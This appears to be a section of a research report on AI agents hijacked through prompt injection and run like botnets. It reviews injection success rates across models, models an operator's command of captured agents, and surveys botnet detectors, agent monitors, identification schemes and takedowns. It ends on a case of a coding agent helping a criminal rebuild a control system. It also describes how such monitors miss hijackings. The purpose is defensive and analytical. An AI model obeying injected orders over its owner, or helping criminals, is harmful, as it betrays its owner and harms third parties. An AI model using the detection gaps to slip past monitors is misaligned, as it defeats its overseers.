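The largest public test of prompt injection is a competition run by the security company Gray Swan. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a round in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in its reply to the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

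Those rates are per attempt, and repeated attempts improved the odds. Even against Opus 4.5, at least one attack succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios. But contestants could see the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, which a real attacker would seldom know. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

The researchers also reran a selection of successful attacks, and many failed on the same model they had beaten before. On the Claude and GPT models, which were among the hardest to attack, at least half of the reruns worked. An operator could expect something similar with a hijacked agent, where an order that worked one day may do nothing the next, even though nobody has changed anything.

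Models have improved since then. The figures below come from Anthropic's own evaluations and a Gray Swan benchmark. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* covers Opus 4.5, the oldest model. The news site VentureBeat covers Opus 4.6, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* covers the two most recent models.

| Model | Where the attack took place | Attempts allowed | Success rate | Reported by |
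|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 4.7% | The Decoder |
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 100 | 63% | The Decoder |
| Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical programs, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical programs, no added safeguards | 200 | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical programs, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
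| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.0% | The Decoder |

Only the last two rows are directly comparable, and the success rate fell by more than half between them. Opus 5, released in July 2026, also resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. The Opus 4.6 rows show that the model was unbeaten in one setting and usually beaten in another, so quoting any one number alone would be misleading.

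The trend continued into the autumn. Anthropic called Claude Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on the external benchmark. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 shows that model matching or beating Opus 5 on every injection test it reports. The card also reports that Opus 5.5, tested as an agent without its production safeguards, refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Resisting injection and refusing harmful work are separate abilities, and the second matters once an attacker's order reaches the model looking like a request from its owner.

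Google DeepMind researchers concluded in November that prompt injection was still unsolved (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*). They noted that attacks from the Gray Swan competition now succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But when they had groups of cooperating AI agents search for new attacks in 100 scenarios, the new attacks succeeded even against the most robust models tested. Every model became less resistant as the attacking agents became more capable.

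Two features of the experiment probably raised its success rates. The Gemini models ran without the protections Google puts around them, and the attacker's goal was a harmless action unrelated to the task, such as making an agent that books tutoring sessions record somebody's health readings. A model that would refuse a plainly harmful action may still carry out a harmless one. But many orders an operator would want to give also look harmless individually, such as searching a mailbox or forwarding a file, which owners ask for every day.

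Kurakin and colleagues found remarkably low resistance in three capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-4.1-Flash. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded between 84% and 90% of the time on three small, older open models, compared with 10.7% on Claude Sonnet 5, though it tested models that process compliance documents rather than agents. These results strengthen the case for worrying about agents that run on models their owners host. No provider can cut those agents off, and they also appear to be the most likely to obey strangers.

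All these tests measure whether a model follows an instruction in outside text on a single occasion. A captured agent may instead have instructions in its memory, which reach the model as part of the agent's own notes, so Yang and colleagues argue that defences aimed at outside text miss them. But if the agent has to fetch each new order from a web page, the order is outside text again, and a resistant model has another chance to ignore it at every check-in.

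An owner who switches to a better model might therefore recover an agent without knowing it was ever hijacked. Spira and colleagues' trials with OpenClaw showed how much obedience can vary with the model. In the population rule, a provider's update would suddenly raise c for every agent that used the old model. But the attacker's instructions would still be in the agent's memory and might work again if the owner later moved to a weaker model.

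The evidence should improve. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan repeated its competition through August 2026 and has started paying for attacks on complete, working agent products. But this work will still measure only whether agents can be hijacked. To test whether they keep obeying, researchers would have to leave them hijacked for weeks and continue sending them orders.

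### What unreliable obedience costs an operator

Unreliable obedience would probably make a botnet of agents less productive without breaking it up. Suppose an operator orders the 2,500 agents from the earlier example to copy some documents. The operator gets results from 1,925 agents if 77% obey, and from 375 if 15% obey. For bulk work such as sending spam or stealing files, the operator can make up for the lower yield by capturing more agents.

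Complicated orders fail more often. If an order takes five steps and an agent gets each one right 80% of the time, it completes the order about 33% of the time, and with ten steps about 11%. An agent that notices a failed step can try again, so the real figures may be better. Still, the long, open-ended orders that are supposed to make a hijacked agent worth more than a hijacked camera are also the most likely to fail.

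An operator who wants something from one particular company can't fall back on 2,499 other hijacked agents if the one in that company's finance department ignores the order. Such an operator has good reason to copy the credentials or install a conventional bot at the first opportunity, as the sceptics expect.

Large numbers also help the operator less if the agents all fail together. Nelson's remark that a swarm doesn't need to be perfect holds when some agents fail and others obey, but thousands of agents running the same model may all refuse the same order. The operator could reword the order, but would first have to find out that the agents had refused it, and an agent that does half the job may send back something that looks complete.

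The more serious danger to an operator is an agent that notices the hijacking and tells its owner, as an agent in Rehberger's position might have done. Suppose each of the 2,500 agents has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so in a given week. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.999²⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 92%.

With 100 agents it would be about 10%. Extra agents make up for the ones that ignore orders, but each one might also report the orders. One report could end the botnet if the agents all read their orders from the same page and the owner passes the report on to the website or the model provider. If the owner just deletes the strange instructions and carries on, the operator loses only one agent.

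## Detecting hijacked agents from network traffic and logs

Owners can't count on a hijacked agent to notice and report the hijacking, so defenders usually have to look for signs of it in telemetry, the records of what machines and programs do. The most successful methods for finding conventional botnets rely on the difference between bots, which follow a program, and people, who use computers at irregular times and for their own purposes. That difference is less useful for detecting hijacked AI agents, because a normal agent is also a program and often runs on a timer.

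### How botnet detectors work

A detector can look for a bot's regular check-ins by recording when a computer contacts a server and comparing that record with a copy shifted in time. If a bot checks in every five minutes, the record lines up with copies shifted by five, ten and fifteen minutes.

In *BotSniffer*, Gu, Zhang and Lee (2008) tested this method on six small botnets built for the purpose. It found five and missed the one whose bots checked in at irregular times. It also wrongly flagged 52 of about 7,300 web servers in three recordings of ordinary traffic, each lasting one to three hours. Many of these false alarms came from harmless programs that made repeated requests, such as one that checked a website for bus times.

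The researchers got better results with BotSniffer, a system that compares machines with one another. It groups the computers that contact the same server and looks for times when most of a group reacts in the same way, for instance by scanning the internet or sending spam. One such reaction might be a coincidence, so BotSniffer keeps a running score for each server. The score rises by ln(θ₁/θ₀) when the group reacts together and falls by ln((1 − θ₀)/(1 − θ₁)) when it doesn't. Here θ₁ is the probability that a group of bots reacts together, and θ₀ is that probability for a group of ordinary users.

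If those probabilities were 90% and 10%, each joint reaction would add ln 9, or about 2.2, to the running total. The researchers set limits of 0.5% for false alarms and 1% for misses, so the alarm is triggered when the total reaches ln(0.99/0.005), or about 5.3. Three joint reactions in a row would therefore trigger it.

BotSniffer detected all eight botnets in its main test. Three came from recordings of real botnets, and the researchers ran the other five in a laboratory. Many botnets at the time received commands through chat servers, so the researchers also tested BotSniffer on the equivalent of 189 days of ordinary chat traffic. It wrongly flagged 11 of 6,848 servers, or 0.16%.

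BotSniffer can only group machines around a central server. *BotMiner* (Gu, Perdisci and colleagues, 2008) removes that requirement so that it can also find peer-to-peer botnets. It groups computers whose connections are similar in number per hour, data per connection and speed, regardless of what they connect to. It separately groups computers that do similar suspicious things, such as scanning, spamming or downloading the same program. It then looks for computers in the overlap between the two sets of groups.

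The researchers tested BotMiner on ten days of traffic from Georgia Tech's College of Computing in late 2007, and added recorded traffic from eight botnets to one of the days. BotMiner detected all eight botnets, finding every bot in six of them, three of four in another and 258 of 259 in the last. Its monitors logged between about 1,700 and 8,300 suspicious events a day, but requiring both kinds of evidence cut false alarms to between zero and nine computers a day, at most about 1% of those on the network.

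The detection rates are a little generous. The recordings of the three largest botnets lacked some or all of the bots' malicious activity, and the researchers assumed that BotMiner would have detected the missing activity, partly because they had seen two of the botnets act maliciously in separate runs.

### Failed look-ups

Bots that calculate domain names, as Conficker's did, leave a different trace because most of their look-ups fail. *From Throw-Away Traffic to Bots* (Antonakakis, Perdisci and colleagues, 2012) describes Pleiades, a system that uses these failures to find a botnet before anyone has captured its malware.

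Pleiades collects a day's failed domain look-ups and groups the names by how they are spelled (length, apparent randomness, common letter combinations) and by which computers looked them up. If many computers look up similar nonsense names, they are probably running the same formula to generate them. Pleiades then builds a statistical model of the names and searches the same computers' successful look-ups for others that fit it, since one of those may be the address where the computers get their orders.

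In laboratory tests on four known malware families, Pleiades classified sets of ten names with a detection rate of 99.7% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. But its harmless examples were the names of popular websites, which are presumably easier to tell from nonsense than people's typing errors are. A 15-month trial at a large North American internet provider, whose servers handled over two million computers a day, is better evidence. Pleiades found twelve name-generating formulas it had not seen before, six of which no one had reported. It also wrongly reported five harmless groups of names, including one from Google's Chrome browser, which looks up three random names whenever it starts.

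Finding the command-and-control server was harder. At a 1% false-alarm rate, Pleiades recognised more than 93% of the servers' domain names for three malware families, but only 78%, 21% and 16% for three others.

### Why address counts mislead

Counting the internet addresses that contact a sinkhole is the easiest way to estimate a botnet's size, but the estimate can be far off, as the Torpig botnet showed. In January 2009, researchers registered domain names that Torpig's bots were due to contact and received their check-ins for ten days. Each bot sent a code derived mainly from its computer's hard disk, so the researchers could count machines as well as addresses.

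They counted about 182,800 machines and 1,247,642 addresses, nearly seven addresses per machine. One infected computer used 694 addresses in the ten days. The ratio was about 13 in Germany and under 2 in the Netherlands, so dividing other address counts by seven wouldn't correct them. Address counts can also be too low, because computers in the same office or home often share an address. In one subset, 9,336 bots shared just 2,753 addresses.

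Counting addresses over shorter periods gave a much better estimate of the number of machines. Torpig's bots checked in every 20 minutes, and few computers changed address that quickly, so the numbers of addresses and machines differed by only 1.3% on average within an hour, compared with 36.5% over a full day. However, an hourly count covers only the bots online at the time, typically about 49,000, or roughly a quarter of all those that checked in over the ten days.

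Counting addresses also overstated the size of botnets other than Torpig. In *Re: NSP-SEC*, a 2010 message to a mailing list for network operators, Lanstein reported about ten addresses per bot over a week in three other large botnets. Lanstein guessed that Mariposa, widely said to have 13 million machines, had well under one million, because the larger number counted addresses over more than a month. Estimates are still rough. The network company Akamai, which helped to disrupt the Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets in 2026, puts them at between 1 million and 4 million devices.

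Counting IP addresses could easily underestimate the number of hijacked agents, because many agents run on a company's servers, where thousands of customers' agents may share a few addresses. The company could count accounts instead, but a researcher running a sinkhole could not.

### Why the signals weaken for agents

A detector that looks for regular contacts would also flag healthy agents that check in on a schedule. OpenClaw, for example, wakes every 30 minutes by default and contacts its model each time, according to Embrace The Red. Defenders could set the detector to ignore the model provider's address, as Gu and colleagues suggest for harmless programs that behave repetitively, but the agent also visits whatever websites its task requires, and many of them will be new to the company's network.

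Similar behaviour across machines is also weaker evidence of hijacking when the machines run agents. A company's agents may all run the same software and do the same job at nine each morning, so they can look like a botnet even when none has been hijacked. Hijacked agents may also carry out the same order in different ways. BotMiner's list of suspicious activities is poorly suited to them too, because an agent can copy its owner's mail without scanning the network, sending spam or downloading a program.

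BotMiner also ignored traffic to the most popular websites to reduce the amount of data it had to analyse. Gu and colleagues describe this step as optional, and defenders looking for hijacked agents would probably have to skip it, since the agent in Rehberger's first demonstration read its orders on GitHub, a popular site. Reading orders from a fixed page also causes no failed look-ups, so Pleiades would have no data to analyse.

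The older methods remain useful against any conventional bot that an agent installs.

*When Agents Look Like Beacons* (Sohail, 2026) tested how standard network tools respond to agents' traffic. The study simulated requests sent through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, along with human browsing and conventional command traffic. Suricata, which compares traffic with known signs of attack, raised no malware alert on any of it despite having more than 44,000 rules. RITA, which scores how regular a computer's contacts are, scored every pattern zero.

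RITA's zero scores for the agent patterns are weak evidence, because RITA also gave zero to the two patterns that imitated a conventional attacker's tool. Sohail says those two recordings lasted only 60 seconds each and contained too few connections for RITA to score. Sohail attributes the agents' zeros to irregular pauses while a model computes its next step. But one agent pattern was regular, and all the agent recordings were just as short, so their length may explain those zeros too.

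Sohail's more general argument, which doesn't depend on the scores, is that a hijacked agent calls the same tools over the same connections as a normal one, and only the content differs. Companies that decrypt their own traffic can read that content, including the commands and database queries an agent sends, but the standard rules don't check it for anything suspicious, so someone would have to write new ones.

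There is even less evidence about agents that run a command channel themselves. According to *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), the agents in the Hugging Face break-in kept moving their command channel among public services and worked from many short-lived test environments, so any one machine held only part of the record of the break-in. The paper finds that nobody has established which kind of detector would catch such activity or how many false alarms it would cause.

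### What else defenders can look at

Even encrypted traffic reveals a lot about which agents are on a network. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of agents that employees run without permission, reviews several attempts to identify them. A system called AgentPrint identified which agent had produced a stretch of traffic with an F1 score of 0.866 (a score of 1 would mean no misses and no false alarms). Another study recognised the underlying model with an average accuracy of 97.7% across models. A company could use such methods to find agents it didn't know it had, but identifying which product an agent is doesn't show who controls it.

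The same traffic can also reveal what people discuss with AI assistants. One group of researchers used packet sizes to reconstruct 27% of assistants' encrypted responses and infer the topic of 53%. Another group inferred conversation topics across 28 models. An employer that records this traffic in detail to protect its agents therefore also collects clues about its employees' private questions.

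Defenders have several other records to draw on, though no single party holds them all:

| Record | Who holds it | What could reveal a hijacking | Main gap | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | The owner's company or internet provider | Repeated visits to a page that has no bearing on the agent's work | Doesn't cover agents that run in the cloud | Shows sites visited, and sometimes topics |
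| Activity on the computer | Whoever manages the computer | An agent that starts unexpected programs | Often can't see into virtual machines; never covers cloud agents | Covers everything else the person does there |
| Prompts and responses | The model provider, or an owner who hosts the model or keeps logs | The operator's order itself | The order may resemble a normal request | Contains the full text of mail and documents |
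| Tool calls | The owner or the agent's vendor | Actions that don't fit the owner's request | Rarely explain why the agent acted | Shows recipients, file names and searches |
| Changes to memory and settings | The owner or the agent's vendor | New standing instructions that the owner never gave | Healthy agents edit their memory constantly | Contains the owner's habits and history |
| Spending | The owner and the model provider | A jump in one agent's use | Misses an operator who sends few orders | Low; shows when and how much someone works |
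| Visitor logs | The website where the orders are | Many agents returning to one obscure page | The website may not recognise them as agents | Shows who reads what |

Defenders may need more than one of these records, as SesameOp's investigators did.

Prompts are the most informative record to monitor and also the most intrusive. Embrace The Red advises companies to monitor them because it is otherwise extremely difficult to work out why an agent did something. It also recommends checking settings files and skills for unexpected changes, and keeping a list of which agents run where. Settings are probably a better place to start than prompts. Agents rewrite their memory all day, but owners change an agent's basic instructions only occasionally, so each change is easier to check, and checking it exposes less of the owner's mail.

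*Detecting Shadow AI* proposes a rule for a computer's own logs that would raise an alert when a program looks up a model provider's address and then opens a command line. The rule would catch agents that run too briefly for a periodic scan to find. But coding assistants that haven't been hijacked also do this for much of the day, so the rule would be better at finding agents than at identifying which ones an attacker controls.

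A model provider could also apply BotSniffer's idea of looking for groups of machines that behave alike. If thousands of hijacked agents read the same command, the provider receives the same text from thousands of unrelated accounts, a pattern no single owner could see. A popular news article would produce much the same pattern, so the provider would also need evidence that the agents were obeying the text. It would also have to compare private data across customers, who may not have expected this. No published study appears to have measured how well this would work.

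### False alarms when hijackings are rare

Suppose a company runs 100,000 agents and an attacker has hijacked 100 of them. A test catches 95% of hijacked agents and wrongly flags 1% of healthy ones. It raises 95 true alerts and 999 false ones (1% of 99,900), so only about 9% of its alerts are right. In general,

share of alerts that are right = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of agents that are hijacked, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. When p is this small, f matters far more than d. A test that caught every hijacked agent would still be right only 9% of the time, but cutting false alarms to 0.1% would raise the figure to 49%.

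The company could instead run a second test on the agents that the first one flagged. If this test detects 90% of hijacked agents, has a 1% false-alarm rate and is independent of the first, about 86 true alerts and 10 false ones remain, so about 90% of the alerts are correct. But the two tests together miss 14 or 15 hijacked agents, compared with five for the first test alone.

The two tests are independent only if a healthy agent that sets off one is no more likely than any other healthy agent to set off the other. This is doubtful, because when an owner gives an agent a new project, the agent visits new websites, uses different tools, writes new notes in its memory and costs more to run, all in the same week. Tests based on records of any two of these changes could easily both flag it. If the second test wrongly flagged 20% of the first test's false alarms instead of 1%, about 200 false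 alarms would remain, and only 30% of the alerts would be correct.

The tests could also miss the same hijacked agents. For example, an operator who sends one small command a day leaves little trace in either the tool calls or the bill.

A 9% success rate can still help an analyst find a botnet, though not every bot in it. An analyst who checked the 1,094 alerts from the first test in random order would reach a true alert after about 11 checks on average. If that agent's records showed which page its orders came from, the analyst could search for every other agent that had read the page, provided someone had kept the records. A hundred agents that share a channel are therefore easier to find than a hundred agents hijacked independently.

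### How well detectors of hijacked agents perform

Published tests of these detectors usually don't show the problem caused by attacks being rare. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases. If half the cases were attacks, the first test in the example above would be right 99% of the time.

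Abbasi and colleagues then ran detectors on records of agents' tool calls. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning that it ranked a random hijacked session above a random harmless one 87.9% of the time (guessing would give 50%). But when only 2% of sessions were hijacked, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Changing only the share of harmless sessions that looked suspicious moved the proportion of correct alerts between 3.9% and 11.7%.

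If one in a thousand agents were hijacked, as in the example, the same detector would raise about 250 false alerts for every true one, and an analyst could no longer expect to find the botnet in a morning. The detector also classifies each session separately, and an agent that wakes 48 times a day might produce dozens of sessions, any of which could trigger a false alarm.

Detectors also did badly on data unlike their training data. Abbasi and colleagues trained several on AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic agent sessions, and tested them on AgentDojo, a benchmark with recorded runs of commercial models. None did better than chance. One design scored 0.996 when trained and tested on AgentDojo, so it had evidently learned the peculiarities of one dataset rather than general signs of hijacking. The detectors that had ranked best also fell behind the others when fewer than about half of the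 tool calls used tools seen in training. Owners often add skills and tools to their agents, so a company would have to keep checking that its detector still worked.

AlignmentCheck, a published monitor that uses a language model, performed better under the change. It gives the model the owner's request and the agent's actions so far, and asks whether the latest action serves some other goal. It had not been trained on either collection and scored 0.930 on AgentDojo. But with an open model and its standard settings, more than nine in ten of its alerts would be false if 2% of sessions were hijacked.

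AlignmentCheck compares an agent's actions with what the owner asked for, so it may be better at detecting a single injected instruction than a lasting hijacking. An agent that wakes on a timer has no new request to compare its actions with, only standing instructions that the attacker may have altered. Both collections in the study consist of separate sessions, so the study doesn't show how well AlignmentCheck would work on such an agent.

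Other results vary widely. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) reviews several detectors. One, trained on 35,000 synthetic records, wrongly flagged 66.7% of harmless data. Another, MindGuard, detected malicious tool descriptions with an average precision of 94% to 99%, but it needs to observe the model's internal workings, so only model providers and owners who host their own models could use it. A third, TraceAegis, had few misses and few false alarms, but it needs labelled examples for each kind of task.

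These results all come from benchmarks. None of the studies followed agents that an outsider had controlled for weeks, and none reports how many real hijackings a detector found at a company.

### Agents that identify themselves

Websites could help find hijacked agents if they could tell which visitors were agents and whom they belonged to. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) describes several ways for agents to declare themselves. A company can publish the name and addresses its agents use, or register them with a service such as Cloudflare, which protects many websites from unwanted traffic. With Web Bot Auth, a newer scheme, an agent adds a cryptographic signature to its web requests, which is much harder to fake than a name.

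All of these schemes are voluntary, so Wang and colleagues tested whether a website could recognise agents that don't declare themselves. They built a website, had seven browsing agents each carry out 1,000 trials of booking flights, shopping and posting in a forum, and asked 56 students to do the same tasks. The agents differed from the students, and from one another, in how they typed, scrolled and moved the mouse. Some agents pasted whole sentences at once, and some jumped straight to a button without moving the mouse across the page. Their classifier detected all seven agents, whereas Cloudflare's bot detection caught only one.

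That is a strong result for seven products on an artificial website, though agents may come to behave more like people. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) extends the approach to the timing and technical details of agents' connections, and *Known By Their Actions* (2026) investigates whether a website can tell which model is driving an agent. This research is about identifying agents rather than detecting whether they have been hijacked. A hijacked ChatGPT agent is still a ChatGPT agent and would sign its requests just as before.

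Signatures could still be useful after someone finds a page of orders. The website could see which companies' agents had been reading the page and tell those companies, which could then look up the accounts. Without signatures, the website would have little more than a list of IP addresses, which would have the same faults as the Torpig count.

Sohail proposes a similar label for company networks. Agents would identify themselves when opening an encrypted connection, so that the company's security equipment could apply separate rules to them. Nobody has yet tested whether this would help catch hijackings, and an attacker's own software could leave the label out.

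Being recognisable also makes agents easier to target. *A Whole New World* (2025) warns that a hostile website can pick out AI agents among its visitors and attack only them. A person who opened the same page to check what the agent had read might see nothing wrong, so investigators need a record of what the agent received.

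## Coordinated takedowns

Once defenders know which server or web page commands a botnet, they can try to cut off its operator without finding every bot. Past takedowns have often cut operators off within hours. Operators who stayed free tended to come back, some within a day and some after months, though many returned with fewer servers or customers.

### Tools and legal authority

Defenders usually start with the operator's servers and domain names. In the United States, investigators can ask a judge for a seizure warrant, which lets them take control of a server or domain from the company that hosts or registers it. A private company can get a similar order by suing the operators, even if it doesn't know their names. Dark Reading's *Botnet Takedowns Spur Debate Over Effectiveness, Ethics* reports that Microsoft had by then disrupted seven botnets through civil complaints.

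Defenders can point a seized domain at a sinkhole and reply to the bots that connect to it. According to eWeek's *Botnet Takedowns* (2011), the FBI seized the Coreflood botnet's servers in April 2011, replaced them with its own, and used those to disable the malware.

Hosting companies and network operators can often shut down command servers without a court order, because their contracts forbid criminal use. FastNetMon's *End may be near for Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets* (2026) reports that the network company Lumen had cut off more than 550 of the two botnets' command servers in four months by discarding all traffic sent to them. Both botnets were still running two months after the article was published. Palo Alto Networks found that Kimwolf's developers had added a backup channel in response to takedown efforts in December 2025.

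Only police can make arrests. *Botnet Spotlight* (Arnold, 2026), a post for the anti-spam organisation Spamhaus, repeats an old saying in the field that takedowns without arrests merely produce smarter criminals. Latrodectus, a malware family that police had acted against, resurfaced in late 2025. Arnold expected a longer-lasting decline in servers for another family, VenomRAT, because police had arrested its alleged developer.

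Several of these parties usually have to act on the same day, or the operator can move whatever is left. In March 2026, authorities in three countries acted together against the Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad botnets. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) describes warrants against US-registered domains, virtual servers and other infrastructure. The Defense Department's criminal investigators carried them out, apparently because the botnets had attacked the department's own network. Canadian and German authorities targeted suspected operators at the same time. The Justice Department thanked 20 companies and organisations, including PayPal and Sony's games division. It also thanked DigitalOcean, from which Kimwolf's operators had rented some of their command servers, according to an affidavit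 cited in Pulsedive's *The Operations of the Swarm*. Akamai had been gathering intelligence and disrupting command servers since late 2025, so the action took months to prepare.

### TrickBot, Emotet and Qakbot

TrickBot began as malware for stealing bank logins, and by 2020 ransomware gangs were using it to get into company networks. That October, Microsoft and several partners obtained an order from a federal court in Virginia, partly by arguing that the malware infringed Microsoft's copyright. Microsoft identified 69 command servers and disabled 62 of them. The operators added 59 more, and Microsoft disabled 58, bringing the total to 120 of 128, or 94%. The operators still kept TrickBot going until early 2022, but the action achieved Microsoft's main goal, which was to keep the botnet from disrupting the November 2020 US election.

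In January 2021, authorities in eight countries took over the servers of Emotet, a botnet that had infected 1.6 million systems. Emotet stayed down until November 2021, when computers infected with TrickBot, a botnet that had survived an earlier takedown, began installing a new version of Emotet.

Qakbot was another piece of malware that ransomware gangs commonly used to break into networks. In August 2023 the FBI and European partners seized its servers, found more than 700,000 infected computers and removed the malware from them remotely. They announced no arrests. Microsoft saw a new campaign spreading Qakbot that December. When the United States charged the alleged leader in 2025, prosecutors said the group had gone on breaking into companies by other means.

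All three operations badly disrupted their targets, but most of the people who knew how to run the botnets stayed free and kept their contacts. Emotet's ten-month absence still greatly benefited the people it would have infected in that time.

### What happened to the four botnets of March 2026

The operators of the four botnets sold DDoS attacks, which flood a target with traffic from many machines at once. The largest attack reached about 30 terabits per second, a record. According to court documents, Aisuru had issued more than 200,000 attack commands, JackSkid more than 90,000, Kimwolf more than 25,000 and Mossad more than 1,000.

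The aftermath is best documented for Aisuru, because the security company Bitsight had been receiving its commands since February. Bitsight's *Who Invited Aisuru to the LAN Party?* reports an average of about 1,559 attack commands a day before the takedown. The commands stopped on 19 March. Bitsight saw none until 15 April, when it found a new version of the malware, although Aisuru may have resumed earlier on a channel that Bitsight couldn't yet follow. From then on, Aisuru averaged 521 commands a day, a third of its earlier rate, with repeated outages lasting several days.

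The botnet's operators had rushed to recover, announcing 123 new command-server addresses in the week of 24 March. After the botnet came back, it usually had only one active server at a time, and the first lasted about a month. Bitsight reads this as a sign of a smaller, half-forgotten operation. The reliance on one server also suggests that defenders had stopped pursuing the botnet, since a single server is an easy target.

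The action also reached a domain that an American warrant could not. Aisuru's bots found their servers through a domain ending in .su, the old Soviet suffix, which is run from Russia. Bitsight's records indicate that the Russian registrar and the registry suspended the domain in the second half of March, while its registration was still paid up. Bitsight doesn't say who asked them to. After Aisuru recovered, it sent 215 attack commands against a hosting company in the same corporate group as the registrar.

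JackSkid returned faster but with far fewer command servers. Nokia Deepfield and Comcast (2026) had counted at least 98 addresses for these servers before the takedown. Four days afterwards, they found new versions of the malware that relied on five. These versions looked up their servers through a naming system on the Ethereum blockchain, where no registrar can suspend a name. Defenders could still disconnect the five servers, but they could not remove the blockchain records that bots use to find replacements.

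KrebsOnSecurity reports that Canadian police arrested Kimwolf's alleged operator, a 23-year-old man from Ottawa, two months later, on 20 May, and that he now faces charges in Canada and the United States. Somebody was still running Kimwolf after the arrest, because on 7 July Bitsight received a Kimwolf command to install software that rents out infected devices for relaying other people's traffic. Aisuru had sent the same command through the same server a week earlier. Mossad was the least active of the four, and there seems to be no public account of what happened to it.

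By the day of the action, several newer botnets had copied Kimwolf's way of spreading (KrebsOnSecurity, 2026) and were competing for the same devices. Disconnecting a camera from one operator does not make it harder for another to infect. JackSkid's malware was designed to remove rivals from the devices it reached.

It is hard to tell whether the action reduced attacks overall. Cloudflare (2026), which protects websites from DDoS attacks, stopped 805 attacks above one terabit per second between April and June, the quarter after the takedown. That was about six times the 130 it stopped in the first three months of the year. The number then fell to 251 between July and September, and Cloudflare suggests that the March action may be the reason, though such a delay would be strange. One kind of attack that bounces traffic off other people's servers also surged in the spring and almost vanished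 by the autumn, which may explain part of both the rise and the fall. Meanwhile, new botnets kept appearing, and traffic from Mirai-type botnets peaked in August.

Spamhaus (2026) identified 14,952 command servers in the first half of 2026, 30% fewer than in the previous six months. A drop that large is encouraging, because Arnold had predicted in January that operators would move to more tolerant hosts rather than give up. But the number of servers is a poor guide to the number of bots. Aisuru's switch to one server at a time would lower the count even if the botnet had kept every device.

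### What takedowns miss

Some takedowns fail because defenders haven't found all the domains that matter. Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues (2013), in *Beheading Hydras*, re-examined three takedowns that Microsoft had carried out through the courts in 2011 and 2012. They began with the domains that each takedown had targeted and searched an internet provider's records for others that had led to the same servers. They kept the ones that known malware had contacted, and compared how often the provider's customers looked up each group:

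ratio = median daily look-ups of the malware's domains / median daily look-ups of the domains taken down

A ratio well above 1 suggests that the takedown missed busy parts of the channel. The ratio was 0.91 for the spam botnet Kelihos and 0.98 for a botnet built with the Zeus malware kit, so those two takedowns covered the known domains well. It was 13.8 for 3322.org, a Chinese domain service that the Nitol botnet used. Two domains can share a server without serving the same botnet, so the true gap may have been smaller, but it was probably still large.

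Kelihos still came back, because its malware had a peer-to-peer backup that domain seizures could not disable. In the Zeus case, Microsoft redirected more domains than its court order named, some of them before the date in the order, and seems to have taken traffic from a sinkhole that another organisation was already running. Nadji and colleagues blame the lack of a common procedure for telling other defenders who is acting against which targets.

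They also studied 45 botnets active in April 2013 and found that 42 had no backup that would survive the loss of their domains. Defenders can't assume the same today, at least for the largest botnets, because Kimwolf and JackSkid both use blockchain names.

Defenders may also deliberately leave a related network out of a takedown. In early 2024, the US government took down one cluster of KV-botnet, a network that Chinese state-backed hackers used, but a neighbouring cluster called JDY kept running. In June 2026, JDY had more than 1,500 devices and was mapping targets that included US military networks, according to *JDY Botnet Evolves After KV Takedown, Targets Military Networks* (Paganini, 2026).

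The most careful measurements of takedowns are for services that sell DDoS attacks to people with little technical skill. Police seized 49 domains belonging to 48 of these services in December 2022, and 13 domains belonging to 11 services in May 2023. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) tracked the services and compared four independent sets of attack records, allowing for seasonal changes and long-term trends.

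After the first seizures, 25 of the 48 services returned, half of those within 19 hours. Attacks fell by 20% to 40%, then recovered within about six weeks. These figures may overstate the effect of the seizures, because attacks often drop around Christmas anyway. After the second seizures, all 11 services returned, half of them within 42 hours, and the number of attacks did not change significantly. Nine of the 11 had been through the first round. They had learned to get a new domain working within about an hour of registering it, and the share of seized domains registered in the United States had fallen from 88% to 69%.

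The returning services' new sites drew 80% to 90% fewer visitors than their old ones, and some operators left the business. But the two largest services survived both rounds of takedowns, and new ones opened. Customers still wanted attacks, so they evidently found other sellers.

Police also targeted the customers of attack services. Britain's National Crime Agency set up fake attack services that warned anyone who registered, and afterwards forum users seemed less likely to believe that buying attacks was legal. An earlier campaign, which cost only a few thousand pounds, used search advertisements to warn British users about the law. It kept attacks on British targets flat for six months while attacks elsewhere rose, but the effect ended soon after the advertisements stopped.

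### A control system in five kilobytes

Seizing a server also forces the operator to build another, but AI agents are making that work trivial. TrendAI's *Six Minutes to Compromise*, published by Trend Micro in July 2026, draws on 200 logs of conversations between a commercial coding agent and the Russian-speaking criminal who controlled eight computers at a dental clinic. Everything the agent needed to set up the control system again fitted into about 5 KB of plain text, or four printed pages.

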